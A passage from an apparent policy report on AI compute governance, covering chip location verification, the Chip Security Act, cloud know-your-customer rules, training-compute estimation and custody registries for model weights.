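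In an earlier run with 30 stations, none of them nearby, the researchers could place a machine in Sofia only within 3,168 km of the nearest useful station. That ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. The owners in the tests were not trying to cheat, and the researchers concede that an owner can cut the power or refuse to run the check. The results support country-level checks on cooperative customers, but how well the method would work against a determined smuggler is still unknown.

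Engineers have also demonstrated signal-delay checks on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Nvidia now offers Fleet Intelligence, software it announced in December 2025 that lets data centre operators monitor their chips. The software estimates where the chips are from the signal delay to Nvidia's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* explains. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that this is about as accurate as other internet-based methods.

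At first, customers could choose whether to install the software. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use it, and that it would check customers' sites after delivery. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is few compared with the nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that the Commerce Department had approved for sale to Chinese buyers alone by May, although none of those had shipped by then.

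### The Chip Security Act

US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others followed with a House version. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export. The copy published by the House China Select Committee would also require licence holders to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its approved location.

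The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a longer and more flexible version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would require Commerce to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. Exporters would then have to secure each covered chip with a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it.

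Besides a signal check, the mechanism could be regular audits at the customer's site or regular statements from a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips. Commerce could also accept other methods that give significant confidence, and could set different requirements for different regions.

The reporting provisions are weaker in this version than in the original. The final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, including when there are signs of tampering, but only after they have had a reasonable time to repair the fault. Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and could demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells or distributes the chips. This would amount to the register that Avellar and Grunewald want, but the text does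 not require it.

The requirements would not cover chips inside the United States, so a smuggler who bought chips there and took them abroad might avoid the mechanism. Chips already abroad would be covered only when somebody re-exported or transferred them. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security.

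Huizenga had already tried to attach the Act to a defence bill in August 2025, through an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee, but it did not become law. The second attempt has gone much further, and by November 2026 the Senate's defence bill contained the Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to put the Act in the final package. She also reports that the package's chip measures had undergone minimal changes. The Act was not yet law in early December because Congress still had to pass the bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

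### The case against tracking

Chip makers have argued that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected that the requirements were untested and might prove unworkable. Critics also pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Supporters reply that the chips already contain the necessary key and would need only a firmware update (new built-in software). IAPS thought this could take as little as six months.

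Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. He acknowledges that they never put this in writing, and Infobae notes that Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that it can comply, because the company is now imposing on some customers much of what its trade association doubted. The objection still has force where smugglers physically control the chips, because nobody has published a large test against such smugglers.

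A second worry is that tracking could create new ways into the chips. Nvidia has warned against backdoors, which would let an outsider enter a chip, and kill switches, which would let an outsider turn it off. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids both. This overstates the text, which prevents Commerce from reading the Act as an order to require a kill switch but doesn't prohibit a company from adding one. Signal checks need neither feature, and Nvidia describes its own software as "read only", according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Any new software can still contain flaws, and a central file showing where every chip is would attract spies.

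Foreign buyers may distrust tracked chips even if the chips work well. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and some customers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the industry group ITI worried that the phrase "workload verification methods" in one version of the bill could mean companies would have to report what their customers compute. Huizenga's June text doesn't use that phrase, but it lets Commerce study later measures against unauthorised use.

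Supporters answer that a delay measurement exposes none of the data on the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that would add delay to its own replies so that they confirmed only that it was in the permitted region. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) suggests that verification could ease sales to countries with a higher smuggling risk, and the June text calls for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips that carry a mechanism. Nobody has yet shown whether foreign buyers would accept verification in exchange for easier access to chips.

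Cost is the weakest objection, at least for the signals themselves. In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Later estimates are higher, at up to $1 million for firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmarks at $25,000 each. By comparison, Nvidia made $2.4 billion in three months from sales of less advanced chips to the China region alone. The cost estimates come from researchers who favour the idea, and they leave out the cost of investigating each failed check.

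Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia could lose foreign customers, and it earns the same from a chip whether or not the buyer later smuggles it. Companies that track shipments of sensitive technology would gain business from a mandate. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that a group of them endorsed the bill in June. ASF and GeoComply, which sells location checks, co-published *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, which predicts that such checks would become the main way of complying.

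### What a location leaves out

A chip can respond to a landmark's signal only when it has power and a network connection. It cannot respond while stored in a warehouse or a shipping container, and smugglers usually divert chips in transit. A missing response is suspicious only if somebody knows that the chip should have been running by a certain date, so signal checks need a register of sales. BIS would then need enough staff to investigate, and Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency as short of money and working with outdated technology.

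Knowing exactly where a chip is does not reveal who is using it or what for. A chip in an approved building in Johor may be running a hospital's software or training a model for a Chinese developer that rents it over the internet. Its reply to the landmark would be the same in both cases. An investigator needs the records of the company that rents out the chip to tell the two apart.

Finding a smuggled chip does not stop it from working. Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year, in which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and have to verify it before connecting. That would give the government some control over their use, but it would also revive fears of a kill switch, which the present bill is meant to ease.

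## What can a cloud provider learn and record about its customers?

A company that rents out chips has to know who is paying, how many chips each customer uses and whether the machines are working. Its records of these things could help an investigator tell whether the tenant of a building in Johor is a hospital or a Chinese developer, without reading the tenant's data. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined how far such records could support AI regulation, using the privacy policies of large and small providers and six interviews with providers.

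### What the provider already sees

| Record | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses, times of log-in | Who the customer claims to be | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most calculation the customer could have done | Hardly, if at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | How busy the chips are, and whether they are working on one job | Yes, but usually by wasting computing power |
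| Activity inside each machine, such as the share of each chip in use | How much calculation took place, and of what kind | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code, data and training settings | What the customer is training, and on what | Providers don't normally look |

A provider knows quite reliably how much hardware a customer rented, but less reliably who the customer was. All providers need billing records, but only some collect detailed data from inside each machine.

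Smaller clouds that specialise in AI keep much the same billing records as Amazon or Microsoft, but they may see less of what the chips are doing. Some rent "bare metal" machines, on which the customer runs all the software, so the provider may be unable to read the chips' activity counters. The provider still controls the network and can measure how much power the machines use.

Providers generally promise not to look at a customer's code or data unless they have permission, need to keep the system running or face a legal order. They can measure power and traffic without breaking that promise, although Heim and colleagues warn that some machine-level records could expose details of the data. Customers may also object that they agreed to metering for billing, not for reports to a government. If the records contain personal data, European privacy law requires a legal basis for the new use.

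### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for providers, including securer and record keeper. As securers, providers would protect the buildings, machines and networks where developers keep their models. In 2024, a security-conscious provider and a careful customer could together keep out most opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not a capable state. As record keepers, providers would retain information on customers and their use of chips, so that investigators could connect a model to a company after an incident. Providers already keep much of this information for their own purposes.

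Providers acting as verifiers would check what customers tell them. If a developer claimed to be training several small models, the provider would compare the claim with the developer's pattern of computing use and alert the regulator if the two didn't match. Providers acting as enforcers could refuse service, slow a job down or close an account.

A cloud provider can easily close an account because it controls the hardware. Blocking a particular model is much harder, because the provider can't see which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. A thief running a stolen copy of Heron on rented chips would look to the provider like any other customer running a large model.

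### From a bill to an amount of compute

A cloud provider can roughly estimate a customer's training compute from its bill for rented chips. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second when working with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so each might average 40 per cent of its peak, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. At that rate, 20,000 chips would take about 145 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

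The provider starts from the bill and works in the other direction:

compute = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed × share of peak achieved

Heron's training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy 20,000 chips for about 174 days and appear on the bill as 83.5 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could do 3 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would do 1.2 × 10^26, which matches the figure calculated from the model's size and training text.

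However, the provider has to guess the 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, the same bill implies 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the legal threshold of 10^26, and at 50 per cent it implies 1.5 × 10^26. The peak speed is also uncertain, because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent use, which implies a peak of 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. With a peak of 10^15, about 38,000 chips would be enough.

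The bill also doesn't show how the customer used the 83.5 million chip-hours, which might have gone into training one large model, training ten smaller ones, or running a chatbot for the public. It is therefore more useful for ruling out a large training run than for detecting one. If the chips could not have reached 10^26 FLOP even at full speed in their fastest number format, the customer didn't complete a training run of that size on them alone, although it may have done part of the work with another provider.

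Direct measurements narrow the estimate of how much computation a customer has used. Counters on the chip record how many instructions it has carried out, and the flow of data to and from its memory gives a second estimate. Power use is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Even a perfect count includes failed runs and side experiments, so it is still an upper limit on the computation that went into any one model.

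### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to have a recognisable pattern, with tens of thousands of chips running at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular ways and sending little to the internet. Inference, which means running a finished model, usually looks different when the model serves the public, because answers go out all day and the load rises and falls with demand.

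To use these differences, a provider would list the few hardware set-ups on which a frontier run is practical and collect examples of known jobs on each. It would then set thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs by type. Customers who wanted one of these set-ups would have to prove their identity and declare their planned use. The classifier would check the declaration against the actual pattern of use, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases.

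The test results that Heim and colleagues cite are encouraging but only partly relevant. Weiss and others reported in 2022 that classifiers could tell apart AI jobs using ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy, based on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. Recognising a model's design is a different task from telling training from inference. Researchers in this field also mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Even if the 5 per cent error rate carried over to a commercial cloud, a provider with 400 large jobs a year would misclassify about 20, and some of these errors could lead to false reports to a regulator.

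Training has also become harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Those attempts are inference and make up much of the run, so a classifier trained on older runs could mislabel it. Heim and colleagues foresaw that providers would have to keep updating their methods as algorithms and hardware changed.

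A customer can also disguise a run, for example by leaving chips partly idle or using unusual number formats, but this costs money. If the disguise cut useful work from 40 to 32 per cent of the chips' peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 87 million chip-hours instead of 69 million. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that adds about $35 million, which might deter a start-up but probably not a government that badly wanted the model.

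### Know your customer, as banks do

An accurate count of chip-hours is of little use to an investigator if the customer gave a false name. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that cloud providers identify large customers much as banks do. The US government would set a threshold of total compute and revise it regularly. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, watch for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the United States would press other countries to adopt similar rules.

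Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese customers from the cloud, which they thought would make American companies lose business and push China towards its own suppliers. They also argued that renting gives the United States more control than selling. An exporter can't recall a chip, but a cloud provider knows how much computing power its customers have used and can cut off their access at any time. But a customer who has finished training can download the weights and leave.

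Much of what banks do to check their customers would also work well for cloud providers. Banks look behind a company's name for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and they may commission an intelligence report on a risky customer. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could be as thorough, since very few customers need enough chips to train a frontier model. Banks are also familiar with "structuring", in which a customer splits a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit, and a developer could split a training run in the same way.

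A cloud provider can see less of what its customers are doing than a bank can. A bank knows the amount and destination of each payment, and the receiving bank has a matching record. A cloud provider knows how much computation a customer uses but not what it is for, and no second company has a record to compare. Banks have also had decades to learn what money laundering looks like, while the main warning sign for compute is still the amount used. Banks in most countries follow common international standards, which cloud providers lack.

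A threshold based on training compute would also miss people who use a model without training one. A single server with eight H100s, enough to run the compressed version of Heron, would do about 10^23 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a thousandth of the usual threshold. Someone could rent it to run stolen weights without facing the identity check that Egan and Heim propose.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

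The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would require providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out servers and chips over the internet, to check the identity of foreign customers of every size. It built on President Trump's January 2021 order against foreign hackers who rent American servers and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

Before opening an account, a provider would have to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If they were, the rule's other requirements would not apply to the account. If not, the provider would collect names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses and the places where the customer would use the service. It would verify identities through documents or other evidence, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used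 it.

Shell companies could exploit the definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. If five foreign investors each held 20 per cent of a company registered in Delaware, none of them would meet the ownership test. If one of them controlled the company, the provider would have to discover that itself. The rule called for "reasonable due diligence" on customers who claimed to be American, but it let each provider design checks to suit its size and risks.

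American providers would also be responsible for foreign resellers of their services. Each reseller would need its own identity checks, and the provider would have to drop within 30 days any reseller it knew had not corrected its faults. But the rule would not cover a Singaporean company that rented out its own Nvidia chips in Malaysia, because it would be neither an American provider nor a reseller of one. Smaller specialist clouds like this could attract customers who wanted to avoid identity checks.

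The rule had a separate reporting requirement for large training runs. A provider that knew a foreign customer planned to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks would have 15 days to report it. The report would cover the customer's identity, the estimated amount of computation, the dates, the type of chip, how the customer protected its weights, and any unauthorised access to them in the previous four years. This would give a regulator information on both chips and weights in one document, which few other schemes do. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later guidance, while Biden's order used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

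Providers could be exempted from the identity checks if they ran an approved programme to detect and stop abuse. The department would also consider whether they cooperated with the police and shared information with other providers. Exempt providers would still have to file the reports on training runs. Fines could reach $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and wilful offenders risked up to 20 years in prison.

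Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, doubted that providers could verify everything the department wanted. Providers would probably have to rely on customers to describe their own security breaches, and a customer with something to hide would not do so. Allison and Triolo also expected questions about the rule's legal basis, a 1970s law that gives the president emergency economic powers.

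They also expected objections from allies, since the rule would send details of foreign companies' training runs to the US government. A group of French experts had already warned President Macron that it threatened trade secrets and could reinforce American dominance. Allison and Triolo suggested that developers report to their own governments instead, which would share selected information with each other. American cloud providers would only confirm that the developer had reported. This would reduce the privacy problem, but would work only with governments willing to take part.

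The department planned to issue a final rule before the end of 2024, but in March 2025 the text was still a proposal. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which had called for the reports on training runs, but not his own 2021 order. The rule's later history is less clear. A House bill from January 2026 would have required the department to mandate identity checks, which suggests that no such duty was in force at the time.

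The department has since used know-your-customer duties more narrowly. Under a policy of 13 January 2026, companies that want a licence to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China must have rigorous know-your-customer procedures, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The department did not then treat cloud services as exports, so an ordinary cloud contract needed no such licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

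### Two House bills in 2026

Representative Josh Gottheimer's January bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to make American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. If a customer had links to a "specified foreign entity", the provider would have to pass the verification to the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency. The term comes from the tax code and includes companies under Chinese or Russian control. If the Commerce Department found that such a customer was using a provider's service for cyberattacks, it would have to ban the customer from that service.

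The bill is much shorter than the 2024 proposal and leaves out several of that proposal's main parts. Its title refers to finding out who is training AI models in American data centres, but the text contains no compute threshold and no duty to report a training run. It also does not mention resellers, so a foreign customer might avoid the check by renting through one, unless the department's regulations closed that gap.

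In June Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House's China committee, introduced a milder bill, the *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which went to the House Judiciary Committee. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a press release from Gottheimer's office, it would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. The law now generally forbids providers to give customer records to the government, so a provider that reports a customer takes a legal risk. American banks, by contrast, have to report suspicious transactions, and the law protects them when they do.

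Moolenaar says in the release that the bill will require providers to verify their users' identity, but the release's description of the bill mentions only voluntary reports, and the bill's official title refers only to exceptions for notifying the government. Removing the legal risk would help a provider that already suspects a customer, but it would do little about a provider that prefers not to look because it may lose a customer worth millions of dollars if it files a report.

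### Developers that own their data centres

Checks by a cloud provider work best when the provider and the developer are separate companies with different interests. Google trains models in its own data centres, so no outside provider can compare its account of a training run with billing records. Heim and colleagues see a similar risk when a provider has a close financial tie to its customer, as Microsoft had with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Both companies profit from fast progress and may prefer that regulators not know about it.

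Egan and Heim suggested that companies with enough of their own chips could keep the same records as a cloud provider, but left the details to further research. Heim and colleagues also suggest whistleblower protection, direct inspections and possibly licences for large data centres. Biden's order had asked owners to report any computing cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations a second and sufficiently fast internal connections. The 20,000 chips that trained Heron would reach only a fifth of that peak. An inspector at a company's own data centre could estimate the compute by counting the chips and reading the electricity meter, but would have to rely on the owner's logs to learn what the chips had been doing.

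## How could records from several providers be joined into one?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on rented chips and divides the work equally among three cloud providers. Each provider's bill implies about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If providers had to report only customers who reached 10^26 FLOP, none of the three would report this developer, even with accurate records. The developer needs no special technique to split the work, because it can do a third of the training with one provider, then move the latest checkpoint to another and continue training there. Heim and colleagues describe this kind of evasion, which also works with several accounts at a single provider.

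Training across many sites is harder, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates, but it may be feasible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulated training runs spread over sites that each had too little hardware to trigger monitoring under one proposed set of limits. In the simulation, 101 such sites matched the training compute of GPT-4, and 625 matched that of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Over connections of 100 megabits per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about three times as much as it would in one place. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments, so the costs are rough.

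A developer that divides a training run among several providers may still have the same legal duties. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists as in force, applies to a model's cumulative training compute. But if the developer understates the total, no single provider has the figures to contradict it.

Records of weights files have a similar gap. When Heron's developer copies the model from an American cloud to a European one, the American provider logs a large outgoing transfer and the European provider logs a large upload by a customer. Unless both logs identify the file the same way, an investigator can't tell that the two entries describe one event.

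### An entry for each side of a transfer

To join the two logs, each cloud can write an entry in the same format and sign it. In this example, Alder, an invented American cloud, sends the four-bit version of Heron to Linden, an invented European one. The hashes are shortened.

| Field | Alder's entry | Linden's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer number | 481 | 481 |
| Model hash | 7c1e…a90f | 7c1e…a90f |
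| Parent hash | 2b64…11d3 (Heron in 16 bits) | 2b64…11d3 |
| Holder | Alder, for Heron's developer | Linden, for Heron's developer |
| Site | Oregon, cluster 3 | Frankfurt, cluster 1 |
| Key policy | Key only for serving program 12 on attested machines | Same |
| Authorised users | Two release engineers, by staff number | Three operators, by staff number |
| Event | Copy sent, original kept | Copy received, hash recomputed |
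| Time (UTC) | 4 December 2026, 09:00 | 4 December 2026, 09:19 |
| Signature | Alder's | Linden's |

Whoever reconciles the entries finds the two with the same transfer number and compares them. Linden must have computed the hash from the file it received, because a hash copied from Alder's message wouldn't show what arrived. The parent hash and key policy must match, and Frankfurt must be on the developer's list of permitted sites. The receipt time must also be plausible. Half a terabyte takes about seven minutes to send at ten gigabits per second, so 09:19 is plausible but 08:50 is not. If everything agrees, both cloud providers sign the combined record, and the number of known copies rises by one because Alder kept its own.

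If Alder records a transfer and no receipt arrives within a day, the file may have gone somewhere else. A receipt without a matching transfer suggests the copy came from a source outside the record. If the hashes differ, the file was damaged on the way or somebody swapped it. Even a perfect match doesn't rule out a second copy that Linden made on arrival and never recorded.

The parent hash could also expose the divided training run. Each provider would record the hash of the checkpoint at the start of its share, the hash at the end, and the FLOP used in between. The final hash of one share would match the first hash of the next, so an auditor could add the three amounts and get 10^26, even if the developer had rented under three company names. However, providers don't normally look at customers' files, so they would depend on the developer to declare the hashes. If the developer changed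 a single weight between providers, the hashes would no longer match.

### Why a later change shows and a missing event doesn't

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a similar ledger for the whole life of a language model. It covers technical events, such as a training run or a deployment, and human decisions, such as who approved a release and on what conditions. To make alterations visible, they link the entries in a hash chain:

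*hₙ* = SHA-256(entry *n*, *hₙ₋₁*)

Each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes "Frankfurt" to "Dublin" in entry 481, that entry's hash changes, but entry 482 still contains the old hash, so an auditor who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.

A forger who controls the whole log can also quickly recalculate every later hash. The chain therefore protects against tampering by its own keeper only if somebody else holds a copy of a recent hash. Ojewale and colleagues suggest lodging hashes with an outside timestamping service. An outside copy also helps detect deletion of the newest entries, because the shortened chain is still internally consistent.

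A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If an engineer copies Heron to a portable drive without making an entry, the next entry follows the last recorded one and every hash is still correct. Key services and nightly storage scans can reveal some unrecorded events, but neither would detect an unencrypted copy on a drive that has left the building.

### A record of provenance and a proof of it

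A provenance record is someone's statement about where a file came from, while a proof lets others check that statement without trusting the person who made it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, illustrate the difference with a weather report. A secure system can prove that the report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. Likewise, Linden's signature proves that Linden claimed to have received Heron in Frankfurt, but not that the file is there.

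Claims about training are especially hard to prove. An engineer who doubts the record of how ordinary software was built can, in principle, rebuild the software and compare the results. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for trained models, because small random differences make each run produce a different result. Repeating Heron's training at full cost would produce a different hash, so the original record is the only authoritative account of how the model was made.

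Hardware attestation can prove some narrower claims. *KNOX* (2026) combines a hash of the model's weights with signed evidence from a graphics chip, so a verifier can check which model produced a given answer. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a certificate for each answer that includes the hash of the weights and the identity of the device. An auditor or a court could check it in five steps, from the hardware maker's certificate to the hash of the answer. Both designs join a model to a machine for only one use of the model, and neither proves that no other copy is running elsewhere.

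They also depend on hardware that its operator may attack. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of models and found that 15 of them build on commercial technology. He judged none adequate against an operator with the resources of a capable state. These are largely one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the 20 for readiness and gave five of them the same rating.

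### Who should keep the joined record?

| Keeper | Who writes | Who reads | Who can falsify it | What a breach would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer and auditors it admits | The developer, in any entry | One developer's copies, sites and staff |
| Each provider, which answers queries | Each provider, about its own sites | The provider, and investigators who ask | A provider, in its own half of a transfer | One provider's customers and their use of chips |
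| An independent body | Developers and providers, who sign their own entries | The body and approved auditors | Sender and receiver together; the body, by omitting entries | The copies and sites of every member |
| A government registry | Developers, under a legal duty | Officials | A developer that files false information; officials who can edit entries | Details of every registered model in the country |

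A record kept by the developer is the easiest to set up. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that trained DeepSeek-V4 models further on Huawei's Ascend chips, has one that covers five stages, from training to evaluation. Each stage stores a record beside the file it produces and sends a copy to a central registry, so engineers can still trace a model's history if the registry is down. This works well for people who want an accurate history, but a developer that wanted to hide a transfer could delete both copies.

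If each provider keeps its own part of the record, Alder can't rewrite Linden's half of a transfer. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies publish "signed pointers" to their entries. A pointer gives the entry's location and a few harmless details, such as the model's hash, while the rest of the entry stays private. But an investigator has to know whom to ask, and in the divided training run no single bill would look suspicious.

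Lowering the reporting level would make it harder to hide a run by dividing it among providers. If providers reported every customer above 10^25 FLOP, a developer would need at least eleven providers to hide an evenly divided run of 10^26 FLOP. At 10^24 it would need 101, but the reports would also cover many more ordinary customers. Someone would still have to add up the figures. Avellar and Grunewald think providers would need a platform for sharing information, like the one American banks use to spot suspicious patterns across institutions. They also suggest that providers report each customer's total compute twice a year. Heron's run took 174 days, so it could begin and end between two reports.

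An independent body could add up the totals and match transfers every day. It could not forge a provider's signature, but it could omit an entry, so members would need to keep signed receipts. Ojewale and colleagues mention a ledger run by a neutral party as an option but don't settle who would pay for it or choose its managers. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) argues that exported AI systems should have an outside overseer and continuously produce evidence of their own compliance. The consultancy cites a Saudi supercomputer as proof that this works, and discloses that it is the approved security consultant there. It also concedes that its two showcase projects had unusual advantages, including support from heads of state. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that a neutral body could work for ordinary providers.

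### The proposal for government registries

Only a government could compel every developer to take part in a joint record. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country run a central database of frontier models. Developers would register a model before releasing it and confirm or update its entry twice a year. The entry would include the model's size, the compute used to train it, the type and origin of its data, the hardware, the security measures and the results of safety tests.

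Registration would not be a licence, and developers would mostly report information they already had. Those that failed to register could be fined a percentage of their annual turnover. Business customers would also have to check that a model was registered before using it, so an unregistered model would lose sales even if officials hadn't found its developer.

The proposal would work well for telling a government which models exist, but much less well for tracking who holds them. It would let developers group related models into a family and keep details of only the most capable ones, so the four-bit Heron in Frankfurt might have no entry of its own. Models would enter the registry just before release, so it would not cover the months when only unreleased checkpoints exist. Developers would also review each entry only twice a year, which is too rarely to track a file that can be sent across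 the Atlantic in seven minutes.

Some of the older registers that McKernon and colleagues use as precedents come closer to tracking custody. The American programme for dangerous germs and toxins registers the organisations that hold them, the people with access and the security measures, and officials check this information through inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration's database of medical devices gives each device a unique identifier to track it through its working life. A custody register for weights would need both features, but weights, unlike germs and devices, can be copied over a network.

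A combination of the four designs looks more promising than any one of them. Providers would keep the detailed entries, an independent body would hold signed pointers to those entries and totals of computing power, and the government would require participation and could demand the details when two entries disagreed. No company could then rewrite both sides' records of a transfer, and a thief who broke into the central body would find much less than if it held the details. This judgement rests on the designs alone, because nobody appears to have tested them against each other.

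### Common identifiers and formats

Joining records requires companies to use the same names for the same things. They could identify a model by a hash of its weights, but they would first have to agree on a standard order and layout, because providers often split a model's files differently to suit their machines. If Alder stored Heron in 100 files and Linden stored it in 64, the hashes would differ even though the weights were identical. Customers also need a common identifier, such as a company registration number linked to the ultimate owner, and each site must have the same label in the weights record as in the chip register.

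There are already several competing formats. The audit-trail paper has its own list of fields, and an industry can add stricter rules. For example, rules for custody records could treat every transfer as incomplete until the receiver enters a receipt. Sharif's draft covers training data, deployments and individual answers as well as the signing of weights. Other developers use the C2PA format, which was originally designed to trace the origin of photographs and video.

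Differences between countries' registration requirements would add work for developers. McKernon and colleagues recommend that national registries follow international standards where these exist, and suggest that one country could accept registration in another. They note that few standards exist yet for model security and testing.

### Secrets between competitors

Cloud providers would be reluctant to show each other their customer lists. Reports of compute use are less sensitive than many alternatives because an outsider can verify how much a developer used without seeing its model design or data, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues. But a rival could still infer from a sudden rise in one customer's use that a new model was coming.

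Cryptography can hide the individual figures. Allen and colleagues list multi-party computation among the standard tools. It lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs. In a simple version, each of the three providers splits its figure into random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The figures below are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Figure split by | Piece for provider A | Piece for provider B | Piece for provider C | True figure |
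|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 5.0 | −4.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Provider B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Provider C | −2.0 | 6.0 | −0.6 | 3.4 |
| Published sum | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

Each provider adds up the pieces it holds and publishes only that sum. The three sums add up to 10, which means 10^26 FLOP in total, but no provider learns how much either of the others supplied. Two providers could still work out the third's figure by sharing their own, and a provider that entered a false number would make the total wrong.

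The providers also have to know that they are serving the same customer. Exchanging hashes of customers' names would not keep the names secret, because so few companies rent 20,000 chips that a rival could hash every likely name and look for matches. A secret key shared by the providers would stop outsiders from doing this, but not the providers themselves. The independent body could do the matching instead, which would mean trusting it with the names.

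### The registry as a target

A complete joined record would give thieves a list of every site that holds Heron, the conditions for unlocking it and the people worth bribing. McKernon and colleagues recommend a confidential, secure registry, and warn that technical details could help less careful developers build similar models. Collecting less information is a more reliable protection than promising to guard it. The central body could hold pointers instead of site addresses, and staff names could stay with the employer.

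The people who read the record should be monitored too. Ojewale and colleagues propose logging each export of entries, so that an auditor who downloads every location leaves a trace. They also warn against using audit logs to justify surveillance of workers or users. The central record also creates a risk if machines must write to it before they can obtain a key, because an attacker who took it offline could stop the model from running at many customers at once.

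### What has been built

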